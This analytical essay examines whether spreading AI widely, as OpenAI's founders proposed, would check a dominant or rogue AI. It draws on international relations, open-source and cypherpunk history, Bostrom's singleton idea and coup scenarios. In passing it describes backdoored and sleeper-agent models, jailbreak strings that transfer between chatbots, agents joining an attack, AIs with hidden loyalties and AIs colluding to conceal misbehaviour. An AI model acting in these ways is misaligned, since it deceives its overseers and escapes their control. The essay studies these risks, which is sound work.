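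An AI that escapes human control is the hardest case. If such failures were rare and independent, many well-behaved AIs might be able to contain the one that escaped. But AIs that share a design can share its flaws. Isaacson writes that Musk wanted OpenAI to be truly open so that lots of people could build systems based on its source code. If they did, a mistake in that code might turn up in most of the AIs that were supposed to stop the bad one.

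Musk may not have thought that having many AIs would be enough to keep a bad one in check. SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should not be concentrated in the hands of* (2016) reports that he told the Code Conference he was less afraid of AI itself than of a very small number of companies having the most powerful systems. In September, he told Altman that he didn't think the main risk was an AI developing a will of its own right away. His answer to the control problem was a high-bandwidth connection between the human brain and computers. He argued that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, there would be no dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively". He said that spreading AI widely "needs to be combined with" this connection, which nobody had built.

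### Would AIs balance each other as states do?

The founders' argument is close enough to balance-of-power theory for the comparison to be useful, though they don't seem to have drawn on it. Scholars of international relations have long studied when a group of rivals will restrain its strongest member.

No world government protects states from each other, so each has to look after its own safety. If one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, they have a reason to arm and form alliances against it, because whoever helps the strongest state win may be its next victim. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that balances tend to form this way even if no state wants one, as long as each wants to survive.

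This fits the founders' fear of Google fairly well, since it explains why weaker actors might combine against a leader, but it fits Altman's answer about Dr. Evil less well. There he had in mind a large majority that punishes any wrongdoer, including one who doesn't threaten most of its members. International relations scholars call this collective security, and it is more demanding because states have to act even against aggressors that don't threaten them. The League of Nations tried it between the world wars. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy completed its conquest.

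Isaacson uses the phrase "checks and balances", which comes from constitutional thought, for the conclusion OpenAI's founders reached at dinner. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison argued that the best protection against a gradual concentration of power was to give each branch of government the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. For example, a president can veto a law, and a legislature can refuse to fund a war. These checks work because the branches have different powers and mostly obey the same rules. OpenAI's founders proposed nothing comparable for AIs. No AI would have had the authority to veto another's actions, so any check would have come from strength, as it does among states.

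Musk appealed to the constitutional tradition through Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote that absolute power corrupts absolutely. On a panel at the Beneficial AI Conference in Asilomar, California, he cited Acton's idea that freedom lies in distributing power and despotism in concentrating it. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) dates the panel to January 2017. The official transcript of Musk's September 2016 interview with Altman does not mention Acton. Acton's idea is a good reason not to give anyone sole control of AI, however well they mean. But he was writing about rulers, and his warning has little bearing on a lone murderer or a machine that nobody controls.

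Even among states, balancing is unreliable. William Wohlforth and colleagues, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), examined eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered all its rivals one after another, partly because their alliances broke down. European states eventually defeated Napoleon, but only after repeated coalitions, and Austria supplied troops for his invasion of Russia before turning against him.

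Cases like these suggest that balancing works only under certain conditions, and the founders gave reasons to expect only some of them among AIs. One condition is that some coalition of rivals must be strong enough to match the leader. OpenAI's openness was supposed to help with this, and it probably would have helped somewhat, though secret improvements could have limited the benefit.

The rivals must also want to resist. States often leave the fighting to others or join the side that looks likely to win. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against those that seem threatening, which are not always the strongest. A company best known for free search and maps might therefore gain a large lead in AI before many people thought to oppose it. Altman's view that most humans are good gives some reason to expect people to resist an obvious villain, but less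 reason to expect them to resist a popular company.

Coalitions also take time. The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France lasted more than twenty years, and the losers of one war could rebuild their armies for the next. Karpathy observed that AI had progressed step by step, which gave some hope that people would have time to respond, but nobody could guarantee that progress would stay gradual.

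Finally, the rivals have to see the danger coming. Large armies are hard to hide, and states keep spies and ambassadors partly to count each other's soldiers. But a laboratory can train an AI in an ordinary-looking data center without telling anyone how capable it is. Even if OpenAI published all its research, people would still not know what Google or a government had built in secret.

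## What did the argument owe to open-source software and the cypherpunks?

Programmers had been arguing since the 1980s about whether to share powerful tools with everyone, and their disputes are a closer precedent for the founders' argument than rivalry between states. Supporters of free and open-source software published their programs so that anyone could study and change them. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy activists who met through a mailing list in the 1990s, spread encryption software so that governments couldn't read everyone's messages. Musk clearly knew and liked the open-source tradition, but the cypherpunks' influence on the founders is much less certain.

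### Free software and many eyes

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, started the free software movement in 1983 for moral reasons. In *Why I Must Write GNU*, a section of his 1985 *GNU Manifesto*, he wrote that the golden rule required him to share a program he liked with other people who liked it. He accused software sellers of trying to "divide the users and conquer them" by making each user agree not to share. He left the lab and set out to write a complete operating system that anyone could copy.

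Stallman cared about the power software sellers have over their users. People who can read and change a program don't have to rely on the seller's goodwill, but Stallman didn't claim that this would make the world safer. He protected that ability with a license that requires anyone who passes on a modified version of a program to pass on its source code under the same terms. OpenAI planned no such rule, and one would have helped only a little against Google, because the usual version of Stallman's license lets a company keep its changes secret if it runs the modified program on its own computers and never hands out copies.

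Eric Raymond, another programmer, made a more practical case in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). He wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system built by volunteers around the world, worked so well. He compared commercial programmers to people building a cathedral, and the Linux volunteers to a noisy bazaar. His best-known conclusion was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he reports Torvalds's correction that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

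Raymond also compared Linux with "other self-correcting systems of selfish agents". This is a bit like the founders' hope that many AIs would restrain one another. But correcting Linux is an easier problem, because nearly all its volunteers want the bugs fixed, even if they are selfish, whereas Dr. Evil doesn't want anyone to fix his AI.

Publishing code also makes it safer only if people check it for flaws. In April 2014, engineers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to protect passwords. The faulty code had been public for two years, but only a handful of people maintained the program, and none of them had noticed the mistake.

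An older idea from cryptography supports openness in a more limited way. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. An army can quickly replace a leaked key, but if its security depends on a secret design and the design leaks, it has to replace all its equipment.

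Kerckhoffs's principle supports openness only for systems that have a secret key, though people sometimes treat it as a general argument. It isn't clear what the key to an advanced AI would be. Computing power may come closest, but anyone with enough money can buy it.

### Spreading encryption to limit the state

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988. He predicted that encryption would let people talk and trade without revealing who they were, and that governments would lose much of their ability to tax and regulate them. He compared this to the way printing had weakened the medieval guilds. May expected the state to warn about drug dealers and tax evaders, and he granted that many of its concerns would be valid. He thought anonymous markets would even make it possible to pay for assassinations, but he still welcomed the technology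 and expected it to spread.

Eric Hughes, a mathematician, made a milder case in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals to the world. He argued that governments and companies had little reason to grant privacy, so people would have to defend it themselves by writing software and giving it away. "Cypherpunks write code," he wrote, and he was confident that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system.

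The American government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, which its export rules treated as a weapon. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Few people wanted one, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. In 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits on encryption, partly because software companies wanted to sell it overseas.

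The cypherpunks mostly got the policy they wanted, but May's larger prediction failed. Governments still collect taxes, and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American intelligence agencies had many ways to gather data without breaking the best encryption. Giving everyone a tool that limits state power in one respect may not change the balance of power much.

The cypherpunks' plan resembles the distributed-AI argument more closely than Stallman's or Raymond's does, because the cypherpunks also wanted to restrain a powerful actor by giving everyone else powerful tools. But their plan required less cooperation than the AI argument. People who encrypt their messages need friends with compatible software, but they don't need their neighbors to join together against the police. Altman's answer to Levy required good people to use their AIs to stop bad actors.

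### What a longer key buys

Spreading encryption also has a mathematical advantage. The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every possible key, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

The standard American cipher of the 1980s and 1990s used 56-bit keys, which allow about 7.2 × 10^16 possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every key in about nine days, and it won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. A 128-bit key has about 4.7 × 10^21 times as many possibilities. The same machine would need around 10^20 years to try them all, billions of times the age of the universe.

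Users hardly notice the extra work that a longer encryption key requires. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced an older cipher in 2001, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes the user's computer about 40 percent more work, but it squares the number of keys an attacker has to try.

Because encryption favors the defender, it is fairly safe to give it to everybody, including criminals. A criminal can use it to hide his own messages, which hinders the police, but it doesn't help him read anyone else's. The defender's advantage has limits. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the standard ciphers, although experts have searched for one for decades. Attackers can also get around the encryption by hacking a phone or threatening its owner.

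No one has shown that AI gives defenders a similar advantage, where a small effort forces an attacker to make an exponentially larger one. The same AI that helps a programmer find and fix a flaw could help a thief find and exploit it, and which of them benefits more depends on practical matters such as who looks first.

Formal verification might be the best candidate for a comparable advantage. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of attack however clever the attacker is. AI might make such proofs much easier to produce. But someone has to write the specification first, and nobody knows how to specify that a population can't be deceived or infected with a virus.

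At least one mathematical result about AI favors the attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a trained model. The developer can then change the model's answers by slightly altering the input, and no one else can realistically find the backdoor by testing. For some simple kinds of network, even having the complete model and its training data doesn't help. This is only one kind of attack, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that if enough people inspect a published AI, they will find every flaw.

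### Proposals for open AI before OpenAI

Others had applied open-source ideas to AI years before Musk and Altman did. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, Hibbard feared that AI would enable a small group to take dictatorial control over everyone else. He argued that AI designers act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and that people can keep those who act for them from becoming corrupt only if they can see what they are doing. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly to humans, and thought the next best thing was to let as many intelligent people as possible examine the design for flaws.

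Hibbard anticipated the Dr. Evil question too. He admitted that open-source AI might help malicious and incompetent people build harmful systems, and answered that "good guy" AIs would have to prevent the "bad guy" ones. Altman gave Levy nearly the same answer seven years later, but Hibbard explained his more fully. He expected AI to progress gradually to the human level, and thought years or even decades might then pass before an explosive increase. That would give democratic governments, which control more resources than any other institution, time to win the race. Hibbard's good AIs would therefore have had government backing, whereas Altman relied on the collective force of ordinary people.

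He also thought governments might have been right to keep the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but he gave a reason for treating AI differently. Leaders who use such weapons destroy productive capacity and lose legitimacy, so they have an incentive to hold back. A small group that used AI selfishly would instead become more powerful, and it could use AI to stop others from developing their own. This is a good argument against trusting a small group with AI, but it doesn't show that giving AI to everyone is safe, since some people want to cause destruction.

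Hibbard's evidence that openness works came mostly from his own experience. In 1989 he released a program for displaying data in three dimensions. He was surprised by how generous its users were, and none of his fears about releasing it came true. He acknowledged that this was anecdotal. The program was also used for drawing weather maps, which few people would want to misuse.

Ben Goertzel had a more direct stake in the question because he had co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008, according to his website. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt said they preferred openness intuitively and couldn't argue for it rigorously. They cited Linus's Law, and they distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if they are "genuine saints". They added that a secret project might not stay in good hands,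 because someone could subvert its leaders, outsiders could take it by force, or a member could defect. Musk made a similar point in 2016 when he worried about a dictator stealing AI.

Goertzel and Pitt took the risk of terrorism seriously. They observed that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public, yet terrorist groups seldom used it. They thought this was because people who join such groups usually can't turn published science into working technology. They didn't know how much protection this gives. It probably gives less as AI improves, because a capable AI could supply the missing engineering skill.

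They also expected any ban on AGI to fail, because countries that ignored it would gain an advantage and AI research is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Altman held much the same view by May 2015.

The sharpest early debate took place on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* wrote that he was reluctant to release work that might help someone build AGI, and listed the institute's secrecy among its problems.

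In exchanges from around 2010 and 2011, one forum member argued that open-source AI would be an equalizing force, because it made it less likely that any group would get far ahead. An opponent replied that this would work only under four conditions, and put a probability on each:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| No AI ever makes a sudden leap in ability | 40% |
| No bad organization adds secret improvements to the shared code | 20% |
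| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance at every stage | 5% |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 50% |

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.2 percent. The opponent didn't explain these numbers, so they aren't worth much, but the conditions are useful. The first three are close to what OpenAI's founders needed to be true, and someone had written them down about five years earlier.

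The supporter of openness was even more pessimistic about the second condition, since he fully expected some organizations to keep their code secret. But he thought sharing would still lead to a more even balance than if everybody kept secrets. If so, the 0.2 percent is an answer to the stronger claim that sharing would produce a perfect balance, which he wasn't making.

They also disagreed about forking, which means copying a program and developing the copy separately. Some programmers had recently forked an office suite because they distrusted Oracle, which had acquired it. The supporter thought people could fork an unethical AI in the same way. His opponent answered that a fork gives you good software of your own but doesn't stop others from running software that harms you. The supporter said that better software would at least help people defend themselves. That is true if defense with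 AI is reasonably effective, which neither could show.

Hibbard returned to the subject in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), two months before OpenAI's launch. By then he was worried that companies such as Google and Facebook could use data on hundreds of millions of people to influence them in ways they didn't notice. He asked for a balance between the companies' valid reasons for secrecy and the public's interest in knowing what they were building. He didn't mention giving everyone an AI in the paper, and in his 2016 reply to Scott Alexander he expected a few large AIs to dominate anyway.

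### What the founders actually borrowed

The best evidence that open source influenced Musk predates OpenAI. In June 2014 he announced that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patented technology in good faith. Musk (2014) wrote in *All Our Patent Are Belong To You* that he had taken down the wall of patents in Tesla's lobby "in the spirit of the open source movement". Tesla had 203 patents and 280 pending applications at the end of 2013, according to Physics Today. Fortune (2014) reported that Musk said the decision reversed his earlier thinking.

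Some of Elon Musk's reasoning about Tesla's patents carried over to OpenAI. He complained that patents "entrench the positions of giant corporations", and he thought a technology company stayed ahead by attracting the best engineers rather than by holding patents. OpenAI's founders later made a promise about patents similar to Tesla's, and they also had recruitment in mind.

Tesla's decision to let others use its patents is a poor precedent for distributing AI. Patent offices publish the inventions they protect, so Tesla revealed no secrets. It also kept the right to sue anyone who acted in bad faith, whereas a laboratory has no such right against a stranger who reads its papers. Musk had patented Tesla's technology because he feared that big carmakers would copy it and overwhelm the company. He changed his mind when he saw that they were barely making electric cars. Google, by contrast,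 was already investing heavily in AI. An electric car also does about as much good whoever builds it, which is less obviously true of AI.

Musk later made the link to open source explicit. "We wanted to have something like a Linux version of AI," he told Isaacson, one that no single person or corporation controlled. The recollection was published in 2023, when Musk was already criticizing OpenAI for abandoning openness, so he had a reason to emphasize the link. The comparison is also inexact. Torvalds has the final say over the official version of Linux, but everyone else's right to copy it and develop their own version limits his power. OpenAI's founders never settled on giving people that right, as Sutskever's January 2016 email to Musk shows.

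The evidence for cypherpunk influence is much weaker. There seems to be no record of Musk, Altman, Brockman or Sutskever crediting May or Hughes with the idea. The announcement, as MIT Technology Review quoted it, called for distributing AI "in the spirit of liberty", but many Americans who have never heard of the cypherpunks would use that phrase.

The closest connection may be PayPal. Peter Thiel co-founded the company that created it, which merged with Musk's X.com in 2000. In *Zero to One* (2014), Thiel recalled that the early team was obsessed with creating a digital currency that individuals would control instead of governments, and that *Cryptonomicon*, a novel full of cypherpunk ideas, was required reading. Thiel was also one of OpenAI's announced donors. Some people around OpenAI therefore probably knew these ideas well, but Thiel didn't make the public case for distributing AI,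 and his support for OpenAI doesn't show that its argument came from the cypherpunks.

There is little sign that the founders had read Hibbard or Goertzel either. Altman did know people close to the LessWrong debate. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for reading drafts of his early 2015 posts on machine intelligence, so he had probably heard the case for secrecy before he chose distribution. But if bad people might have a powerful tool, letting good people have it too is an obvious response, and the founders could easily have thought of it themselves.

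### Patches and recalls

Programmers can publish imperfect software because they can fix it later. When engineers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a corrected version came out the same day, and many website owners hurried to install it because the flaw put them and their customers at risk. Old copies survived, but they mostly endangered whoever kept using them.

A laboratory that publishes a trained AI model can release a better version later, but it can't recall the first one. If the model turns out to help people build weapons, those who want weapons will keep the version they have rather than install one meant to restrain them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it or switch it off for everyone at once, though this only delays the harm if others are about to build something similar.

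The cypherpunks saw the permanence of published software as an advantage. Hughes wanted software that no government could take back, and once PGP had spread around the world, prosecuting Zimmermann would not have removed any copies. That was a reasonable risk for encryption, because a copy in the wrong hands does limited harm. For a dangerous AI, the same permanence makes a mistaken release much more harmful. It also strengthens the case for waiting, since a developer who holds a model back can still publish it later.

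Linus's Law doesn't apply well to AI either. A programmer can read source code and see that a line is wrong, but a trained neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them. Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing a published model, and they can test it more thoroughly if they have a copy. But correcting what they find may require new training, which can be expensive and cause other problems. Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than fixing it, but with AI, fixing it may be harder.

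These objections apply more to powerful trained models than to most of what OpenAI promised to share in 2015. A paper or a short program for training a small network is much like other scientific work, and other researchers can check and improve it with little danger.

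## Is one dominant power more dangerous than many?

OpenAI's founders described one dominant AI as the danger and many AIs as the remedy. Bostrom, who had been writing about the same choice for a decade, separated the question of how many powers there are at the top from the question of how many people have a say in what those powers do. The founders usually treated the two as one question.

### One power can answer to many people

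In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. The machine might do little more than guarantee security while people lived as they liked. In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several independent actors hold comparably powerful AI and none is supreme.

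This gives four kinds of future:

| | Few people decide | Many people decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | A world dictatorship | A democratic world republic |
| **Multipolar outcome** | A handful of rival dictators or companies with powerful AI | Many states and individuals with comparable AI |

In his paper on openness, Bostrom applied the distinction to OpenAI. He quoted Musk's hope that wide access would leave no "small set of individuals who can have AI superpower", and agreed that openness would probably make it harder for a small group to capture the future. But openness would also make a singleton less likely, and he warned that this reduced chance might be catastrophic, so someone could oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

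The founders mostly compared the top left of the table with the bottom right. When Altman told Levy that nothing could counteract a single supremely powerful AI, his alternative was AI for everyone. He didn't discuss one AI under democratic control, or a few rival dictators with an AI each, who might check one another but leave everyone else powerless.

Bostrom wanted a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. He also thought it could prevent extreme inequality. He worried that a single state or elite group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to take enormous resources, and he thought a singleton created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google, but their remedy was almost the opposite. A world of many actors would also be in serious trouble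 if some technology made attack much easier than defense.

Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilization does. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to a better example in a neighboring country, but a singleton has no neighbors. Surveillance might also let it prevent any internal challenge and last forever. Bostrom suggested that cryptography could make some centralized kinds of singleton harder to form, a modest version of what the cypherpunks hoped for.

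Nick Bostrom thought a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international organizations. The trend isn't uniform, though. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

### How a small lead becomes a decisive one

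A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarizes the chapter of Bostrom's book on this idea. By her account, Bostrom observed that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He argued that the same lead would matter much more in a fast takeoff.

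A lead of a given length matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI's capability, on some measure, doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, and the rival is still a serious competitor. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader's AI is about 67 million times as capable, and the rival is effectively no competition.

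Openness could help by shortening the lead. Even if AI capability doubled every week, a leader one week ahead of its rival would have an AI only twice as capable. So distribution could in principle work in a fast takeoff, but only if the leader published everything almost immediately. OpenAI's plan didn't require Google or anyone else to do that.

The best-known argument about takeoff speed took place in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to the foreword to the book collecting the debate, they disagreed in particular about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. One project might therefore get far ahead before anyone could copy it.

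Hanson expected gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people made inventions over decades or centuries and each invention helped with the next. Grace quotes Hanson as recalling that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of architecture, a system's overall design, make a huge difference, and that getting lots of details right mattered more. If progress consists mostly of such details, a single team is unlikely to discover enough of them to outrun the rest of the world.

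Later events partly support each side. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, an architecture that proved very important, contrary to what Hanson's experience suggested. But Google gained no decisive advantage from it, because other laboratories, including OpenAI, read the paper and built on it. These events don't test Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about an AI that can do the research itself.

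Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a further reason for doubt in a guest note to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group that keeps one to itself will fall behind unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

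Some readers replied that a group could conquer the world without outproducing it, as when Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from European diseases and many local allies. This objection weakens the example as a case of superior technology, but it isn't very reassuring, since an AI might recruit human allies too.

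Openness could even help a small group win, by leaving fewer ideas to discover. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose AI still needs *k* key ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one within some period, while a larger team has a higher probability *q*. The team is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If *p* is 9.5 percent and *q* is 63 percent for a team of ten, the team is about 7 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, but about 13,000 times as likely when five are.

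When researchers publish their ideas, fewer remain to be found, and a big team loses most of its advantage over a small one. If enough computing power is already available and the last idea sets off a hard takeoff, openness makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. The founders wanted openness to make that less likely.

### Would many AIs protect people?

The founders hoped that if takeoff was slow enough to produce many comparable AIs, the well-behaved ones would contain any that went wrong. Bostrom called this line of thinking "quite problematic" and gave several reasons.

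Many AIs might restrain one another without helping humans. Bostrom pointed out that *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with other hominid species, and that having many competing modern humans did little to improve those species' long-term prospects. The analogy is limited because Neanderthals didn't design modern humans or choose their goals. It applies only if people fail to control most of their AIs. But the founders were counting on having many AIs partly to protect against that failure.

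The AIs might also share a flaw. If nine guard AIs each have a 10 percent chance of a fault that makes them useless in a crisis, and the faults are independent, the chance that most of them fail is about 1 in 1,100. If the fault is in code that all nine share, the chance is 1 in 10. Bostrom thought open development might make such shared faults more likely.

There is some evidence that AIs from different companies can share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and his colleagues used openly available language models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see, though much less often on Anthropic's Claude. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that many agents from one developer had joined a single attack. This is relevant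 to the danger of similar AIs failing together, but not to whether AIs with rival owners would balance each other.

A group of AIs can also do harm that none of them would do alone. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Regulators reported that year that one large automated sell order had set off a chain of reactions among other trading programs. Those programs were very simple compared with advanced AIs, which might interact in stranger ways but might also find better ways to cooperate than humans have. For example, two programs that can read each other's code may be able to verify a promise that two people would have to take on trust.

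Even if a balance of power protected people for a while, Bostrom wasn't confident it would last. One AI, or a coalition of them, might make a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

He did set out assumptions under which having many AIs would help. One was that AIs with different goals would restrain one another even if they had the same design. Another was that different developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would have little reason to build an AI that didn't work entirely in his interest. A third was that no AI would be strong enough to seize control, alone or with allies. The AIs might then compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, much as companies do.

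This picture probably also needs a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Bostrom suggested that without one, the world might look more like 17th-century Europe. The AIs would be the stronger states, and human populations would be the small principalities that hoped to stay safe by joining the winning coalition. Many small German principalities survived until Napoleon's time, partly because the Holy Roman Empire gave them some legal protection, but the Thirty Years' War killed millions of people in central Europe.

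If having many AIs did help with control, a single developer might be better placed to create them, because it could make them evenly matched. But its AIs would probably be more alike than those of separate developers, and so more likely to fail together. Openness would tend to increase the number of developers but also make their designs more similar, so Bostrom couldn't say whether it would make the world's AIs more diverse.

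### Competition among digital workers

A multipolar world could go badly even if nobody attacked anybody and every AI obeyed its owner. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run, including electricity and hardware, and earns $30, its owner will keep copying it, and so will every competitor. The price of the work will fall until another copy would earn no more than the $1 an hour it costs. A human doing the same job would then have to compete at about that price.

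Bostrom worried that the software workers might be able to suffer. Owners would have strong incentives to make them work as hard as possible and spend nothing on their comfort. A country could pass laws to protect them, but the business might move abroad, and software can move much faster than people. He compared the result to the world described by Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until most people have barely enough to live on.

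Giving everyone an AI wouldn't solve this problem, because each new owner would have the same incentive to make copies. A single dominant power could limit copying everywhere, and so could a treaty that every important country signed and enforced.

The worry about suffering, unlike the danger to human wages, depends on digital workers having experiences, which nobody knows how to establish. Even if they do have experiences, a poor and busy life might still be worth living, as Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of copied human minds. Bostrom would presumably reply that competition favors whichever programs work best, and there is little reason to expect those to be the happiest or most valuable.

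### How a few people could seize power

The strongest recent case for the founders' side concerns coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and this spreads power through society. AI that surpasses the best human experts could remove the need for these people.

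A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs loyal only to him. Competition between armies might push governments to adopt such systems before anyone built proper safeguards. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because AIs could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

An AI might also have a secret loyalty. A chief executive could order his AIs to build the next generation with a hidden allegiance to him, and that generation could pass it on until it reached the AIs that run an army. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had already trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The researchers had planted it deliberately in a model much weaker than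 the ones Davidson and colleagues have in mind, so the experiment shows that secret loyalties are possible but not that they are likely.

Finally, a few people might get exclusive access to AIs that excel at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computers performing about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AIs were as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them. Even 1 million would give a conspirator a large workforce. A coup may not need overwhelming force, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when they could stop other troops from intervening.

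This weakens Alexander's reply to the founders, that governments already restrain companies that grow too powerful. A government can do that because people will enforce its orders, so a company might escape if AIs inside the army were secretly loyal to it. And in many of the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the person seizing power already runs the government.

The danger of a coup is much greater if a single project leads the field, but it remains if there are several, because a president can misuse AI bought from competing firms. If there were many AI powers, each could suffer a coup, leaving the world with a handful of rival dictatorships. And if one country were far enough ahead in AI, whoever seized control of it might go on to dominate the rest of the world, creating the worst kind of singleton.

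Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that partly resemble OpenAI's original plan, but they would distribute access to AI without giving everyone complete control of it. They want developers to share powerful AI with several independent groups, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid centralizing development unless other risks require it. They also want AIs to refuse to help with coups, and security strong enough to keep everyone, including senior executives, from using versions without this safeguard. A developer that published a powerful model's weights would give up that protection, since anyone with the hardware could remove the safeguard.

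Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would try to seize power, and they accept that experts disagree about when AI will become capable enough. They also admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while working toward a coup. Still, their argument requires only very capable AI and a person willing to misuse it, not a hard takeoff or an AI that escapes control. Many people in history have been willing to misuse power.

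### Harm without a villain

Other researchers worry more about a world in which nobody seizes power. AI researcher Andrew Critch pointed in 2021 to processes that continue no matter who takes part. He gave wars and economies as obvious examples in a passage circulated by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. If one general or company drops out, another takes its place.

Critch imagined companies gradually handing their management to AI because the ones that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and grow too complicated for people to follow. Eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. No one intends this, and if someone shut down one company, its competitors would take its place.

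One objection is that AIs that really served their owners would warn them, and the owners could then ask their governments to act. That might well work within one country, but it would be harder if the companies could move to a country that welcomed their business. Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve this kind of coordination problem.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and many colleagues divided the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when AIs want the same thing but get in each other's way, and conflict happens when they want different things. Collusion is the most awkward for the founders' argument, because the AIs cooperate when people need them to compete. For example, an AI meant to report another's misbehavior could help hide it.

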